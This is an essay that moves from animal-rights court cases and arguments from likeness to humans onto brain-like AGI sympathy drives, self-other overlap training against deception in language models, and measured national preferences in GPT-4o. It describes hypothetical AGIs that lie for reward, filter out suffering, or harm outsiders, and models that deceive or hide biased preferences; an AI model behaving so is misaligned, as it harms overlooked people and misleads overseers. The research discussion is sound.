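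Two judges dissented. Judge Wilson wrote that it didn't matter whether Happy was a "person", because courts had used the writ for enslaved people, wives and children when the law gave them few rights or none. DiFiore called the comparison "odious". She also wrote that legal rights often come with legal duties, which the human species can bear and animals can't. Wilson answered that children and profoundly disabled adults have rights without duties, and that federal law already gives eagles a right not to be captured or killed.

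In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court rejected a similar petition for five elderly African elephants. A lower court, taking the project's claims as true, had accepted that the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary. The supreme court held that the state's habeas corpus law covers only a "person", and that nobody qualifies as one by passing "some type of autonomous capacity test". It added that the project's petitions in other states had all failed, and that the legislature was the place to seek new rights for animals.

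Later courts have been no more receptive. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, a Pennsylvania decision about five more elephants, Kunselman (2026) wrote that "chattels have no right to the Great Writ." In July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear a case about chimpanzees in a zoo. Justice Elizabeth Welch would have heard it because of evidence that chimpanzees "think, feel, love, grieve, and yearn", according to Coleman (2026) in *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees From Zoo*. Hawaii's supreme court has been considering a case about two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, in which the Nonhuman Rights Project has again relied on experts in elephant cognition, as Fern (2026) explains in *Elephant Cognition Experts Make the Case for Mari and Vaigai's Liberty*.

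Likeness to humans has persuaded individual judges but no American court. In New York and Colorado, the judges didn't dispute that elephants have remarkable minds, so more evidence about those minds would not have changed either result.

### Three objections to asking for likeness

Bryant objects that arguing from likeness to humans makes difference a ground for exclusion and invites endless demands for proof, because opponents can always ask for one more similarity. This has partly happened in the dispute over pain in fish, where sceptics have asked for evidence of the right kind of nerve fibre as well as a forebrain organised like ours.

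In his dissent, Wilson accepted the argument from likeness to humans when he defended Happy, an elephant, but he also gave a reason not to help most other animals. To reassure the majority, he wrote that elephants' complex minds and social lives make them unique, and that the answer would be entirely different for earthworms, pets and many animals in medical research.

The legal scholar MacKinnon (2004), in *Of Mice and Men*, compares the argument for protecting animals because they resemble humans with sex equality law, in which women had to show that they were like men before courts would treat them equally. This won women some cases, as in 1971, when the US Supreme Court struck down an Idaho law that preferred men to women as administrators of estates, since both could do the job. But in 1974 the same court let California leave pregnancy out of a disability insurance scheme, partly because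 the scheme divided people into pregnant women and everyone else, rather than into men and women. The comparison gave women little help where they differed from men. MacKinnon asks why animals should have to be like people before people will leave them alone. She sees the real problem as the power that men have had over women and people have over animals.

The philosopher Nussbaum calls Wise's method the "So Like Us" approach. She objects that it keeps the old idea of a ladder of nature with humans at the top, and only moves a few species up to our level. It offers nothing to pigs, chickens or polar bears. People also tend to choose tests they are good at. Humans would win a contest in language, but birds would win one in remembering distant places, and most animals would beat us at smelling.

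She adds that the approach draws attention to the wrong behaviour. A documentary about Wise shows apes using sign language, which is impressive but plays no part in the life of wild apes. She compares it to a pet trick, and finds it hard to see why Wise admires apes who sign but condemns teaching them karate kicks. She thinks we should ask what each kind of animal needs for its own form of life, whether or not humans need the same things. On this view, Happy's strongest complaint is that she has little space and no elephant companion, when elephants are social animals who walk long distances.

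At least one court has reasoned in this way. In 2020 the Islamabad High Court held that every animal has a right to live in an environment that meets its behavioural, social and physiological needs. It treated separating an elephant from its herd as a wrong because of the nature of elephants. Judge Rivera, the other dissenter in Happy's case, quoted the judgment at length.

### What can be said for likeness

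One reply to Bryant and Nussbaum is that the argument from likeness can treat likeness as sufficient for protection without treating it as necessary. "Protect an animal if it is like us" doesn't imply "don't protect it if it isn't", so a campaigner could win rights for apes by this argument and for chickens by another. The reply is logically correct but may not help much in practice. If a court protects elephants because of their human-like minds, a poultry company's lawyers can cite that reason against protecting chickens.

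A more practical reply is that judges decide new cases by comparing them with old ones, and the old cases about liberty are all about humans. Nussbaum herself calls it a shrewd guess that Wise had to begin where his audience was. Bryant's own later work also shows how hard the comparison with humans is to avoid. In her 2025 article she considers whether some animals make moral decisions comparable to ours, because courts often deny animals rights on the ground that they can't bear duties. But arguing from likeness has not worked so far, and she finds that animals have gained very little from having their cognitive abilities recognized. American zoos must give elephants some intellectual stimulation, for example, but may still keep them in cramped enclosures.

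The best defense of using likeness to humans is that we rely on it to tell which beings feel. We each have direct knowledge only of our own feelings, and we infer that others feel from their resemblance to us. We do this even with other people, and much more with animals that can't tell us anything. Nussbaum's approach has the same problem, because she gives rights to sentient animals and so needs a way to tell which animals are sentient. The markers of sentience in the LSE review all start from what accompanies pain in humans.

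### Evidence of feeling, or the reason it matters

This reply defends a different use of likeness from Wise's. Likeness can be evidence that an animal feels, or it can be the reason the animal's feelings or interests count. A doctor examining a patient who can't speak looks for a grimace because people in pain often grimace. The grimace is evidence, and nobody thinks the pain would matter less if it didn't show.

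If scientists discovered that an animal with no human-like behaviour suffered intensely, anyone who had used likeness to humans as evidence of suffering would have made a mistake and should now protect the animal. Someone who thought likeness itself was the reason for protection would have no mistake to correct, since the animal would be as unlike us as before.

The octopus is a good test because it is clever but lives very differently from us. Most octopuses live alone, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so they have no family to mourn and little chance to learn from their elders. An octopus would do badly on a list of human-like traits that included culture, empathy and understanding other minds. If protection depended on those traits, even an octopus being cut up alive would have a much weaker claim than an elephant. But in Crook's experiment, injured octopuses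 came to prefer the place where they had received a painkiller, as a rat might. That likeness is good evidence of pain, and if the octopus is in pain, its lack of a family is no reason to ignore that pain.

Human-like capacities can still matter because they affect what can harm an animal. Wilson inferred from the project's evidence that Happy knew her companion had died and that she was alone. An animal without memory or social bonds couldn't suffer from that. Animals with these capacities may therefore need additional protection, such as company, but a burn doesn't matter more when it happens to them.

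A standard based on typical human capacities can also be tested on humans who lack them. Infants, people with advanced dementia and some people with severe cognitive disabilities can't reason, plan or bear duties as most adults can, yet they have rights. If reason is the requirement, these people don't meet it, and if the requirement is low enough for all of them to meet, some animals meet it too. Philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases. *The argument from species overlap*, by Animal Ethics, uses a less insulting name for it.

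In 2017 a New York appeals court considered this point in a case about two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, and answered that infants and comatose people are still members of the human community. The Nonhuman Rights Project has published the ruling with critical notes. New York's highest court declined to hear a further appeal in 2018. One of its judges, Fahey (2018), agreed with that decision in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery* but not with the appeals court's reasoning, which he thought relied only on the fact that a chimpanzee isn't human. He wanted courts to ask whether a chimpanzee is "an individual with inherent value".

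The table shows who would have a claim to protection under three different reasons for giving it.

| | Human-like intellect | Capacity to feel | Being human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | yes | yes | no |
| Octopus | doubtful | probably | no |
| Laboratory mouse | no | yes | no |
| Newborn baby | no | yes | yes |
| Person with advanced dementia | no | yes | yes |
| Permanently unconscious person | no | no | yes |

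Intellect is the worst of these reasons, since it would leave babies unprotected. Sentience, the capacity to feel, would protect nearly everyone, but not a permanently unconscious person, whom most people would still think it wrong to use in experiments. Anyone who relies only on sentience has to explain why that would be wrong by appealing to the wishes the person once had, or to the effects on relatives and society.

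Anderson (2005), in *Animal Rights and the Values of Nonhuman Life*, rejects the idea that rights come directly from an individual's capacities. She argues that if a parrot and a disabled child could each learn language only up to a toddler's level, the child would have a right to lessons and the parrot wouldn't, because human life depends on language and a parrot's doesn't. She also argues that relatives who found a woman with advanced dementia naked and eating from a bowl like a dog would be right to be shocked, even if the woman didn't mind. Human dignity requires clothes and a spoon, but dressing and spoon-feeding a dog would only make it ridiculous.

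These examples show that species and relationships affect what we owe to someone, but not that an animal's pain matters less. Anderson thinks that animals have rights, and that by taking them into our society we acquire a duty to provide for them. She allows people to kill mice that infest a house, even painfully if necessary, because the mice can't negotiate or keep the peace. That reasoning doesn't cover mice bred for the laboratory, which haven't infested anyone's house. She counts laboratory animals among those with more extensive rights than wild ones, whereas American law leaves purpose-bred mice out of its protection.

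Some philosophers object to comparing animals with disabled people. *Animal Rights*, a chapter for the *Palgrave Handbook on the Philosophy of Rights*, reports that Eva Kittay and Alice Crary think the comparison describes disabled people in simplistic and degrading terms. Lori Gruen and Robert Nozick warn that it could lead people to treat those humans worse instead of treating animals better. This is a serious reason for care in public argument, especially since supporters of eugenics once ranked people by intelligence. But it doesn't show that the reasoning is wrong, and basing protection on sentience avoids ranking by intellect.

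### Putting humans first

The philosopher Carl Cohen defended a human-centred ordering in 1986. He argued that rights belong only to members of a moral community, who can make moral judgements and govern themselves by moral rules. Animals can't do this, he concluded, so researchers who experiment on them violate no rights. Infants can't do it either, but Cohen and later defenders such as Roger Scruton reply that we should look at the kind of being, not at each individual. Humans normally develop moral judgement, they reason, so all humans belong. Shelly Kagan suggests instead that it might matter that a disabled person could have had such capacities.

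It is not obvious that we should treat an individual according to what is normal for its group. If a single chimpanzee could reason and argue as well as we do, Cohen's view would seem to deny it rights because other chimpanzees can't, which few people would be willing to justify to that chimpanzee.

*Animals and Animals* (2010) argues that apes should not have the same moral status as humans because humans have a far greater capacity for moral responsibility. Humans do have that greater capacity, but it seems a better reason for giving us more duties than for giving apes less protection. The law, for example, protects small children more than adults, even though adults have more responsibility.

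Even so, putting humans first may be right. Wilson, who wanted to give Happy a hearing, thought that humans should have greater rights than elephants, "if only because we make the rules". But *The Ark of Ends* (2025), a reply to another defender of human priority, separates the claim that we should help a human before an animal when we can't help both from the claim that we may harm animals to help humans. A parent may rescue their own child from a fire before a neighbour's, but may not take the neighbour's kidney to save the child.

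Ranking humans above other animals gives no reason to rank those animals by how closely they resemble us. Cohen's test excludes both chimpanzees and crabs, because neither can govern themselves by moral rules. He also accepted that animals "surely ought not to be made to suffer needlessly", which applies to any animal that can suffer, whether or not we can read its face.

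## Which humans an AGI with human-like social instincts would protect

A court must protect a newborn baby or an unconscious patient even if the judge feels nothing for them. Sympathy depends on something we notice about the other being, and it can fail to arise. Some researchers hope to make an AGI care about people by giving it something like human sympathy. If they succeeded, the AGI might also fail to care about some beings, possibly including some humans.

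### Human drives as a starting point

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has worked on this idea in the most detail. He studies brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AI that would match human abilities by running learning and reward algorithms like the brain's. In *My AGI safety research* (2024) he describes his main project as reverse-engineering human social instincts.

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts nearly blank and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed by the genes and supplies rewards, so that pain feels bad and eating when hungry feels good. The Asterisk essay *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* shares this view and explains that the learning part could learn almost anything, and the steering part determines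 what it has to learn.

Programmers would write the equivalent of the steering part for a brain-like AGI. Its core is the reward function, the code that scores what the AGI does or thinks so that the AGI learns to seek high scores. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, imagines that a team has built a callous AGI of this kind that will lie to get its reward, and asks him what reward function to write instead. He would start from the human one. Some people act in ways that lead to a good future, so a sufficiently human-like AGI could too, and if no people can, humanity has no hope anyway.

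He would not copy everything, since nobody wants an AGI with bloodlust or teenage angst. He would keep two drives:

- Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering.
- Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that people we care about approve of us. Over time it also leads people to take pride in being honest or kind when nobody is watching.

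Byrnes thinks an AGI needs both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. An AGI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, because that would produce the most pleasure. Approval Reward would push it to respect what people want. Byrnes isn't confident in the plan and expects his imagined scenario to end in human extinction, but he prefers the plan because the others he can think of seem worse.

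### The objection from animals

A reader raised an objection in the comments on Byrnes's review of his research in 2022. It runs roughly like this:

1. People have a lot of empathy for other humans, less for apes, less again for the mammals they farm by the billion, and almost none for microbes.
2. The instinct behind this pattern seems to be to treat others kindly in proportion to how similar they are to oneself.
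3. An AGI would be very unlike humans, and much more like other AGIs.
4. So an AGI with our instinct would be kind to other AGIs and might care about us as little as we care about microbes.

The reader added that even an exceptionally good person worries little about microbes, so we have no example of the instinct working across a gap as large as the one between humans and microbes. The first premise is well supported, since people's empathy for animals in photographs fell steadily with the animals' evolutionary distance from us.

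Byrnes rejected the second premise. Dogs can be nice to humans and to goats, which look, sound and smell different from dogs, and he doubts that dogs know what they themselves look like. He thinks people care about elephants because of their cute faces and the way they move, and that similarity itself matters little.

He suggested that the brainstem uses crude rules to guess whether something is a person. Its face detector, which researchers have studied a little, seems to respond mainly to three dark blobs of about the right size in an upside-down triangle, like two eyes and a mouth. Programmers could make an AGI's detector respond to whatever they liked. He thought it would be easy to build an AGI that found cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting.

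The dog is a weak example, because people bred dogs to get on with humans, and dogs that guard goats usually grow up among them. But the reply's main point is sound. The objection is based on the assumption that we compare others with ourselves, whereas Byrnes thinks we compare them with a built-in template. Evolution made the human template fit humans, so for us the two comparisons give nearly the same results. They would give different results for an AGI with a template for human faces and voices, which would respond to humans however little it resembled them.

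Even with this reply, the account depends on likeness. The AGI would care about people because they resemble the template, and whatever the template is, some people resemble it less than others.

Byrnes also worried that adult social emotions might develop only after many live conversations, which would make training an AGI slow and expensive. The emotions might also be so interconnected that programmers couldn't remove envy without damaging the rest.

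### From a face to a feeling

Byrnes gives a fuller account of the mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). It has four steps:

1. The brainstem detects signs of another human, such as a face, a way of walking, a voice or a soft touch. These signs all switch on one signal, which means roughly "I am thinking of a fellow human".
2. Learning spreads the signal to situations without those signs. Someone with an innate fear of scuttling spiders comes to feel uneasy about cobwebs, or when told that a spider is behind them. In the same way, the signal comes on when someone thinks about a friend who is far away.
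3. While the signal is on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily sensations. Any idea of a feeling that is active at that moment, such as stress, is therefore probably about the other person, and the steering subsystem treats it that way.
4. The brain turns the other person's apparent feeling into a reward or a punishment. Their pain feels bad to us if we see them as a friend and good if we see them as an enemy, and the effect is stronger if dealing with them seems important. Most people react more to their boss's mood than to a neighbour's.

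Put roughly as a formula:

sympathy = person detected (1 or 0) × friend or enemy (+ or −) × importance × how the person seems to feel

If any term is zero, the sympathy is zero too. Byrnes is sure of the first two steps, fairly confident of the third, and calls the fourth speculative and oversimplified at best. Neuroscientists have not found the circuit, and he can only guess where some of its parts are.

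An AGI's sympathy would start with a person detector, the mechanism that flags something as a fellow person. Byrnes thinks programmers could build one with ordinary machine learning. They could then have the AGI watch a lot of YouTube and talk with live people, so that its concern spread beyond the detector's original cues. That training would have gaps, since few videos show people in nursing homes or remote villages.

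### How sympathy fails, and why people let it

*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) lists five ways people fail to sympathise with someone who is suffering. Most correspond to a term in the formula, but inattention prevents the calculation from starting. The last column below combines Byrnes's suggestions for an AGI with some obvious extensions.

| Failure | Example | What an AGI's designers could try |
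|---|---|---|
| Not paying attention | looking away from a beggar | reward the AGI for attending to people |
| Not seeing a person | noticing someone's deformities instead of their face | train the detector on more kinds of people |
| Seeing an enemy | enjoying a rival's defeat | fix the setting at "friend" |
| Seeing someone unimportant | forgetting a cleaner's troubles but not the boss's | set a minimum importance for everyone |
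| Misreading their state | thinking a quiet patient is comfortable | teach the AGI more about how people show feelings |

Fixing the setting at "friend" looks easy, and Byrnes thinks it might be a good idea. Sympathy for the victim is enough reason for an AGI to stop a bully, even if it feels no spite. But in his account, we use our own feelings to recognise other people's, so an AGI that had never felt spite might not recognise it in others.

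The importance term may be harder to correct. In humans, it depends on how much we stand to gain or lose from dealing with someone. A very powerful AGI would have little to gain or lose from most individuals, so its sympathy for nearly everyone could be weak even with a perfect detector.

People also have a motive to avoid feeling sympathy. If someone's suffering is unpleasant to us, we can stop the feeling by helping them or by no longer noticing. Byrnes thinks looking away is the simplest option, though people can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, doesn't matter or is really fine. He finds it more puzzling that anyone pays attention to a suffering friend. His explanations include love, anxiety that forces our attention, and the pleasure of imagining that others admire our compassion.

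This fits the experiment in which people saw less mind in a cow when its caption said it was going to a slaughterhouse. An AGI with Sympathy Reward would have the same motive to avoid noticing suffering, and would be better able to do so. A person who wants to avoid sad news must keep turning it off, but an AGI that controlled its own cameras and data could filter out suffering altogether.

Psychologists call this failure dehumanisation when the victims are human. *Experimental Evidence of Peer Gender Nonconformity Triggering Dehumanization in Children* (2025) distinguishes blatant forms, such as calling people insects, from subtle ones, such as crediting them with fewer thoughts and emotions. It cites research linking dehumanisation to more support for violence against people and less willingness to help them. Its role in mass killing is less certain. *Dehumanization and mass violence*,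 a study of Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945, notes that there is little hard evidence of the link and that some scholars think others have overstated it. Killers may also fully understand that their victims have minds.

Drawing attention to a victim's feelings might reduce harm. *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* reports that people who saw more capacity for feeling in animals were less inclined to harm them for gain, and that seeing more intelligence in animals had a separate effect. The evidence is indirect. The experiment changed how much feeling people saw in animals, and seeing more feeling was associated with weaker intentions to harm them, but the experiment's overall effect on those intentions could have been zero.

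### Tuned to people, not animals

In the 2026 post, Byrnes returns to whom an AGI would care about. He worries about false negatives, in which the AGI would be as indifferent to humans as most humans are to bacteria, and false positives, in which it would spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears instead of on people.

He expects no clean boundary. Humans reliably care about their families and reliably don't care about bacteria, but they differ over flies. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post, or because their friends have started to. He also speculates that realistic statues seemed alive to adults in the ancient Near East until some time between about 1300 and 800 BC, which would explain why people fed and dressed their idols. If he is right, the same innate detector can lead to very different concerns in different cultures.

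His "gut" feeling is that an AGI should be "specifically tuned to care about people, not animals". Animals would then be treated as well as people wanted, and he says people mostly want them treated well "when it's costless".

An AGI that took its concern for animals from human wishes would reproduce the pattern behind the octopus-farm bans and the exclusion of the purpose-bred mouse. But it might also lower the cost of protecting animals, for example by inventing cheap replacements for animal experiments, and then our existing good wishes would protect many more of them.

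Tuning the detector to exclude animals might also make it worse at detecting people. Looking for three dark blobs in a triangle is a very loose test, which cartoons, elephants and most unusual human faces can pass. A stricter test that rejected chimpanzees would have to rely on finer features that some humans lack, such as a typical nose and jaw shape or fluent speech.

### People whom a cue would miss

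Nobody has built such an AGI, so we can only reason about which people its detector would miss from the cues it might use.

| Who | Cues that are missing or unusual | What might still reveal them |
|---|---|---|
| People known only from text or statistics | all of them | a learned link between words and people |
| People with severely disfigured faces | the usual arrangement of features | voice, movement, conversation |
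| Newborn babies | speech, walking | face, touch, crying |
| People with advanced dementia | coherent speech, often expression | face, voice, touch |
| Deaf people who sign | speech | face, gestures |
| People who are completely paralysed | speech, movement, expression | face, medical records |
| Digital minds | all of them, unless they have an avatar | how they behave and how they work |

The first row is the most important, because an AGI in a data centre would encounter most people as text, account numbers or totals in a spreadsheet. If it planned a dam, the villagers downstream might appear only as a population figure. Humans can care about people they have only read about, which Byrnes explains by the learning in the second step. But our learning starts from thousands of hours with parents and friends. We don't know whether an AGI's concern would spread as far if its learning started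 from videos and conversations.

Byrnes gives disfigurement as an example of why an observer might fail to see someone as a person. Human observers can usually correct for this because they know the person is human and can talk to them, but a programmed detector that relied on faces alone could not. It would have the same problem with someone whose face was bandaged or covered.

Babies have human faces but can't talk. If a designer used fluent conversation as the main cue, perhaps because it excludes animals, the AGI would leave babies out. It might recognize someone with advanced dementia as a person by their face but find little expression it could read, and so could still conclude that nothing was wrong.

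Approval Reward would do little to protect a newborn or a person with advanced dementia. It makes an agent want others to think well of it, but the newborn has no opinion of the AGI, and the person with dementia may not remember what it did. Both would depend on the AGI's sympathy, or on its pride in being the sort of agent that looks after them.

An AGI with these instincts could misjudge digital minds in both directions. A copy of a human brain running on a computer, if anyone ever made one, might feel as much as the original person but have no face or voice. A chatbot with a lifelike avatar would set off every detector but might feel nothing. Byrnes regards the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA, as a real case of misplaced sympathy. That judgement is right only if LaMDA had no feelings, which a face detector cannot establish.

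### Eight million people

A person detector that missed 0.1% of humans would miss 8 million of the world's 8 billion people. The 0.1% figure is invented, but that error rate would be impressive for most software.

If the misses were random, repeated looks would correct most of them. A detector that randomly fails to recognize a person on one look in ten would miss one person in a thousand on three looks in a row, or 8 million people worldwide. After six looks, it would still have missed only one in a million, or 8,000 people. But if it missed those 8 million because of their faces or the way they speak, it would probably keep missing them for the same reason, however many times it looked.

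The misses would also be concentrated in particular groups. Suppose 1% of people, or 80 million, have a condition that causes the detector to miss one in ten of them, and it misses nobody else. It would again miss 8 million people. The designers could truthfully report 99.9% accuracy, although accuracy for the affected group was 90%. If they tested the detector on 10,000 people chosen at random, they would find about ten misses, all among the hundred or so people with the condition. They would have to test that group separately to measure its miss rate reliably.

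A more sensitive detector would miss fewer people but produce more false positives. If the AGI came across 800 billion things that are not people, such as dolls, statues, photographs and animated characters, and the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, the AGI would worry about 800 million objects, a hundred times the number of people the detector missed. But wasted concern is usually the lesser mistake, as Birch argues about animals. A more sensitive detector therefore seems safer, as long as the AGI can later learn that a doll feels nothing.

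People also fail to sympathize with some others, but they don't all overlook the same ones. A man whom strangers avoid may have a sister who adores him, and a nurse may understand patients whose feelings others can't read. An AGI that made many of the world's decisions would overlook the same 8 million people every time, as would thousands of copies that shared the same detector.

People the AGI did not care about directly would still have some protection. If it cared about a woman who cared about her brother, it would have a reason to help him. Most of these people would have someone like her. The worst off would be those nobody else was looking out for, just as, under Byrnes's plan, animals would be worst off where people had no strong feelings about them.

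### A list, a test or an exemption

Legislators have drawn the line around protected animals in three main ways, and an AGI's designers could copy any of them.

| Method | In animal law | For an AGI | Whom it could leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | "vertebrates other than man" in Britain's 2006 Act | every member of the human species | digital minds, and any human it fails to identify |
| Test of evidence | the LSE review's eight criteria | anything that shows enough signs of feeling | people who can't show the signs |
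| Exemption by use | mice bred for research | everyone, unless caring would obstruct certain work | whoever is in the way |

A list that includes every human is the best protection for babies, people with dementia and people with unusual faces, because nobody on it has to prove that they qualify. Byrnes doesn't know how to give a brain-like AGI a goal that is a complicated idea stated in ordinary language. He thinks a goal has to be a simple or concrete concept, something the system can check immediately, or something connected with people's feelings. "Human being" may be concrete enough, but the list's weakness is that the AGI would still need a detector to recognise humans.

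Lists also go out of date. Britain's, for example, once protected only one kind of octopus. Byrnes describes a similar dilemma for an AGI's values. If designers fix them permanently, the AGI can't improve morally, and if they don't, nobody can predict what it will want after it has learned much more than we know. He leans towards leaving the values unfixed, partly because human values already develop that way, and trusts the AGI to take care of the values it thinks important. A compromise for a list of protected beings would be to let the AGI add entries but never remove any.

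A test based on evidence of sentience adapts better and could cover digital minds or animals. But its designers would have to decide what happens when the evidence is poor, as it is for a paralysed person or someone known only as a name in a database. A low standard of evidence, like the one Birch proposes for animals, would help. Tests that work for octopuses might not work for machines, though, because an AI trained on human writing could describe pain convincingly without feeling any.

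An exemption by use would be the most dangerous of the three. Just as American law leaves out the mice that laboratories need most, an AGI with such an exemption would care about everyone except the people who made its task harder. Probably nobody would write that into the code on purpose, but the motive to stop noticing suffering could have the same effect, because it would be strongest where relieving the suffering would most hinder the AGI's task.

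An AGI could protect people without feeling sympathy for them. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives don't have to resemble ours, as long as they lead to safe behaviour whenever the AI has a chance to do something dangerous. A firm rule against killing people would protect even those for whom the AI felt nothing, just as murder law protects people from those who feel nothing for them. But the AI would still have to recognise everyone who is a person for the rule to protect them all.

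### Does empathy come free with learning?

Byrnes thinks sympathy needs special machinery, but Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that it arises from the way brains learn what is good for them.

A brain can't experience every possible situation, so it has to predict how rewarding a new one will be from its resemblance to old ones. The brain probably represents "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in overlapping ways, since storing every concept twice, once for oneself and once for others, would be wasteful. A system that has learned that the first is bad will therefore tend to rate the second as bad too. In this account, empathy begins as a useful mistake, and evolution and culture then strengthen or suppress it.

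Millidge predicts from this that empathy should be greater for beings more similar to oneself and fade gradually with difference. As evidence, he cites the decline of empathy with evolutionary distance. He also expects nearly all mammals to have some empathy, and points out that rats will refuse to pull a lever for food if it gives another rat a painful shock. To show how empathy can be suppressed, he cites brain recordings from Jewish Israeli and Arab Palestinian teenagers. Their brains responded at first to people on both sides, and then the response to the other side faded.

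If he is right, the reader's objection to Byrnes is much stronger, because an AGI would care about us only as far as the way it represents human experience overlapped with the way it represents its own. Training on human writing might increase that overlap. But an AGI that lived in a data centre, had no body and could copy itself would have experiences very unlike ours and more like those of other AGIs. Millidge suggests that designers could measure an AGI's empathy with test cases during training and edit its internal representations to extend that empathy to humans.

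Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) with a comparison between tofu and feta. They look alike and people eat both with a fork, but someone who likes tofu won't keep liking feta for that reason after tasting it. The brain learns to tell them apart because they have different consequences. In the same way, when I eat I stop being hungry, and when Ahmed eats I don't, so the brain should soon learn to value the two differently. Any spillover from one to the other would be a baby's mistake that "doesn't even last five minutes". Since adults still care about each other, he thinks an evolved mechanism must stop learning from correcting the mistake.

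One commenter suggested that children might learn to care because their comfort depends on their parents' wellbeing. Byrnes answered that people drop many childhood habits when their circumstances change, so caring learned this way should disappear once they can support themselves.

His argument is convincing for a system that goes on learning from its own rewards. The animal evidence doesn't distinguish between the two accounts, because both predict that empathy falls with evolutionary distance. On Millidge's view, close relatives have experiences more like ours, and on Byrnes's, they look more like the human template. Teddy bears are a better test because people can feel sorry for a toy with no inner life, which is easier to explain with a crude face detector than with similarity of experience.

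*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* proposes that simulating other people to predict them brings with it a weak drive to do what they would like, so more capable AI might also be kinder. But people also simulate others to beat them. A commenter on Byrnes's post described chuckling at the imagined dismay of an opponent who had just lost a close game. And if the hypothesis is true, an AI would be kindest to the people it could simulate best, who are probably those who write a lot.

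### Training a model to treat others as itself

If overlap between self and other doesn't last by itself, designers could try to train it in. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues did this with three language models, to make them less deceptive, in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024). They took the idea from neuroscience. People who have performed extreme acts of altruism show more overlap in one brain region between their responses to their own pain and to other people's, and people with psychopathic traits show less.

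In the test, the model is in a house with a burglar named Bob. One room contains a cheap item and the other an expensive one, and both want to steal the expensive item. Bob asks which room it is in, and the researchers counted it as deception if the model pointed him to the wrong room.

The training used pairs of sentences that were identical except that one was about "you" and the other about "Bob". It adjusted the model to reduce the difference in its internal activity at one layer between the two sentences. The model was never rewarded for honest answers. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers.

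| Model | Before | When asked to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100 | 100 | 9.4 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100 | 100 | 2.7 |

The effect was large and held when Bob was renamed Oliver, but it didn't always carry over to new stories. In a treasure hunt, the two larger models completely stopped deceiving, but the smallest still deceived almost every time. The models could still distinguish their own information from Bob's beliefs, although the largest got this wrong about 5% of the time after training. The two larger models also did slightly worse on a general test of ability.

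These results show that designers can increase the overlap, at least in a narrow setting, but they don't show that the models cared about Bob. A model that confuses Bob's question with its own will recommend the room it would choose for itself, which happens to be the honest answer. Bob was also an easy case because his goal was the same as the model's. The experiments didn't include a baby or anyone else with different needs. The results also don't address Byrnes's point about learning, because these models stopped learning when their training ended and a brain-like AGI would not.

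Treating others as oneself can also be a mistake. Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues built a system that infers another agent's goals by analogy with its own, so that an agent that likes green balls can better understand one that likes red balls. This works when the goals correspond. Byrnes points out that people who reason this way sometimes give others what they would like for themselves, and an AGI whose needs were electricity and spare parts could make much worse guesses about what a person wants.

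### Maternal care

In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. He argued that a mother and her baby are our only good example of a more intelligent being letting a less intelligent one control it.

An instinct to protect helpless creatures, like the one parents have towards babies, would avoid two of the problems with copying ordinary sympathy. Parents don't need a baby to be important or powerful, to praise them, or to speak. An AGI with this instinct would favour babies and people with dementia, whom a test based on conversation would miss.

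*What can we learn from parent child alignment for AI*, an essay by a father, suggests that evolution has solved the problem of making one being care about another in the special case of parents and children. He says he would usually put his children's interests before his own, but acknowledges that many parents neglect or abuse their children.

Parental care is also the most selective kind. A ewe learns the smell of her own lamb within hours of its birth and butts other lambs away. Reed warblers will feed a cuckoo chick much bigger than themselves because it is begging in their nest. Many human parents love adopted children as their own, but few would treat every child equally. A maternal AGI would need a way to tell who its children were. If its designers let it learn this from the people who looked after it, its children might be the staff and customers of one company, and, like a devoted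 mother, it might be willing to harm other people for their sake.

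## How current AI models weigh people, animals and other AIs

People can already ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose life matters more. These models are not brain-like AGI, and their answers are poor evidence of how copied social instincts would behave. A language model learns mainly by predicting text that people wrote, and its developers then train it further to be helpful and harmless. It has no built-in person detector, and in a written conversation its only information about people and animals comes from words. Its answers can show which attitudes a model picks up from human writing. When researchers say that a model "prefers" an outcome, they mean only that it picks that outcome more often.

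### Trading lives between countries

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. In one set of questions, the outcomes were different numbers of people from different countries being saved from terminal illness. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options because some models keep choosing the same letter when they have no preference.

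They then gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², chosen to fit the answers as closely as possible:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the function that turns a gap between two bell curves into a probability. Equal averages give 50%, and a gap as large as the square root in the formula gives 84%. For each country, the researchers then fitted a curve showing how utility rises with the number of people, N:

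utility = a × ln(N) + b

The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which a model assigns both the same utility. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about 10 American lives equalled one Japanese life. Nigerians ranked highest and Americans lowest, with Pakistanis above Chinese people. In a similar test on religion, about 10 Christian lives equalled one atheist life. The same model may answer that it prefers no nationality when asked directly.

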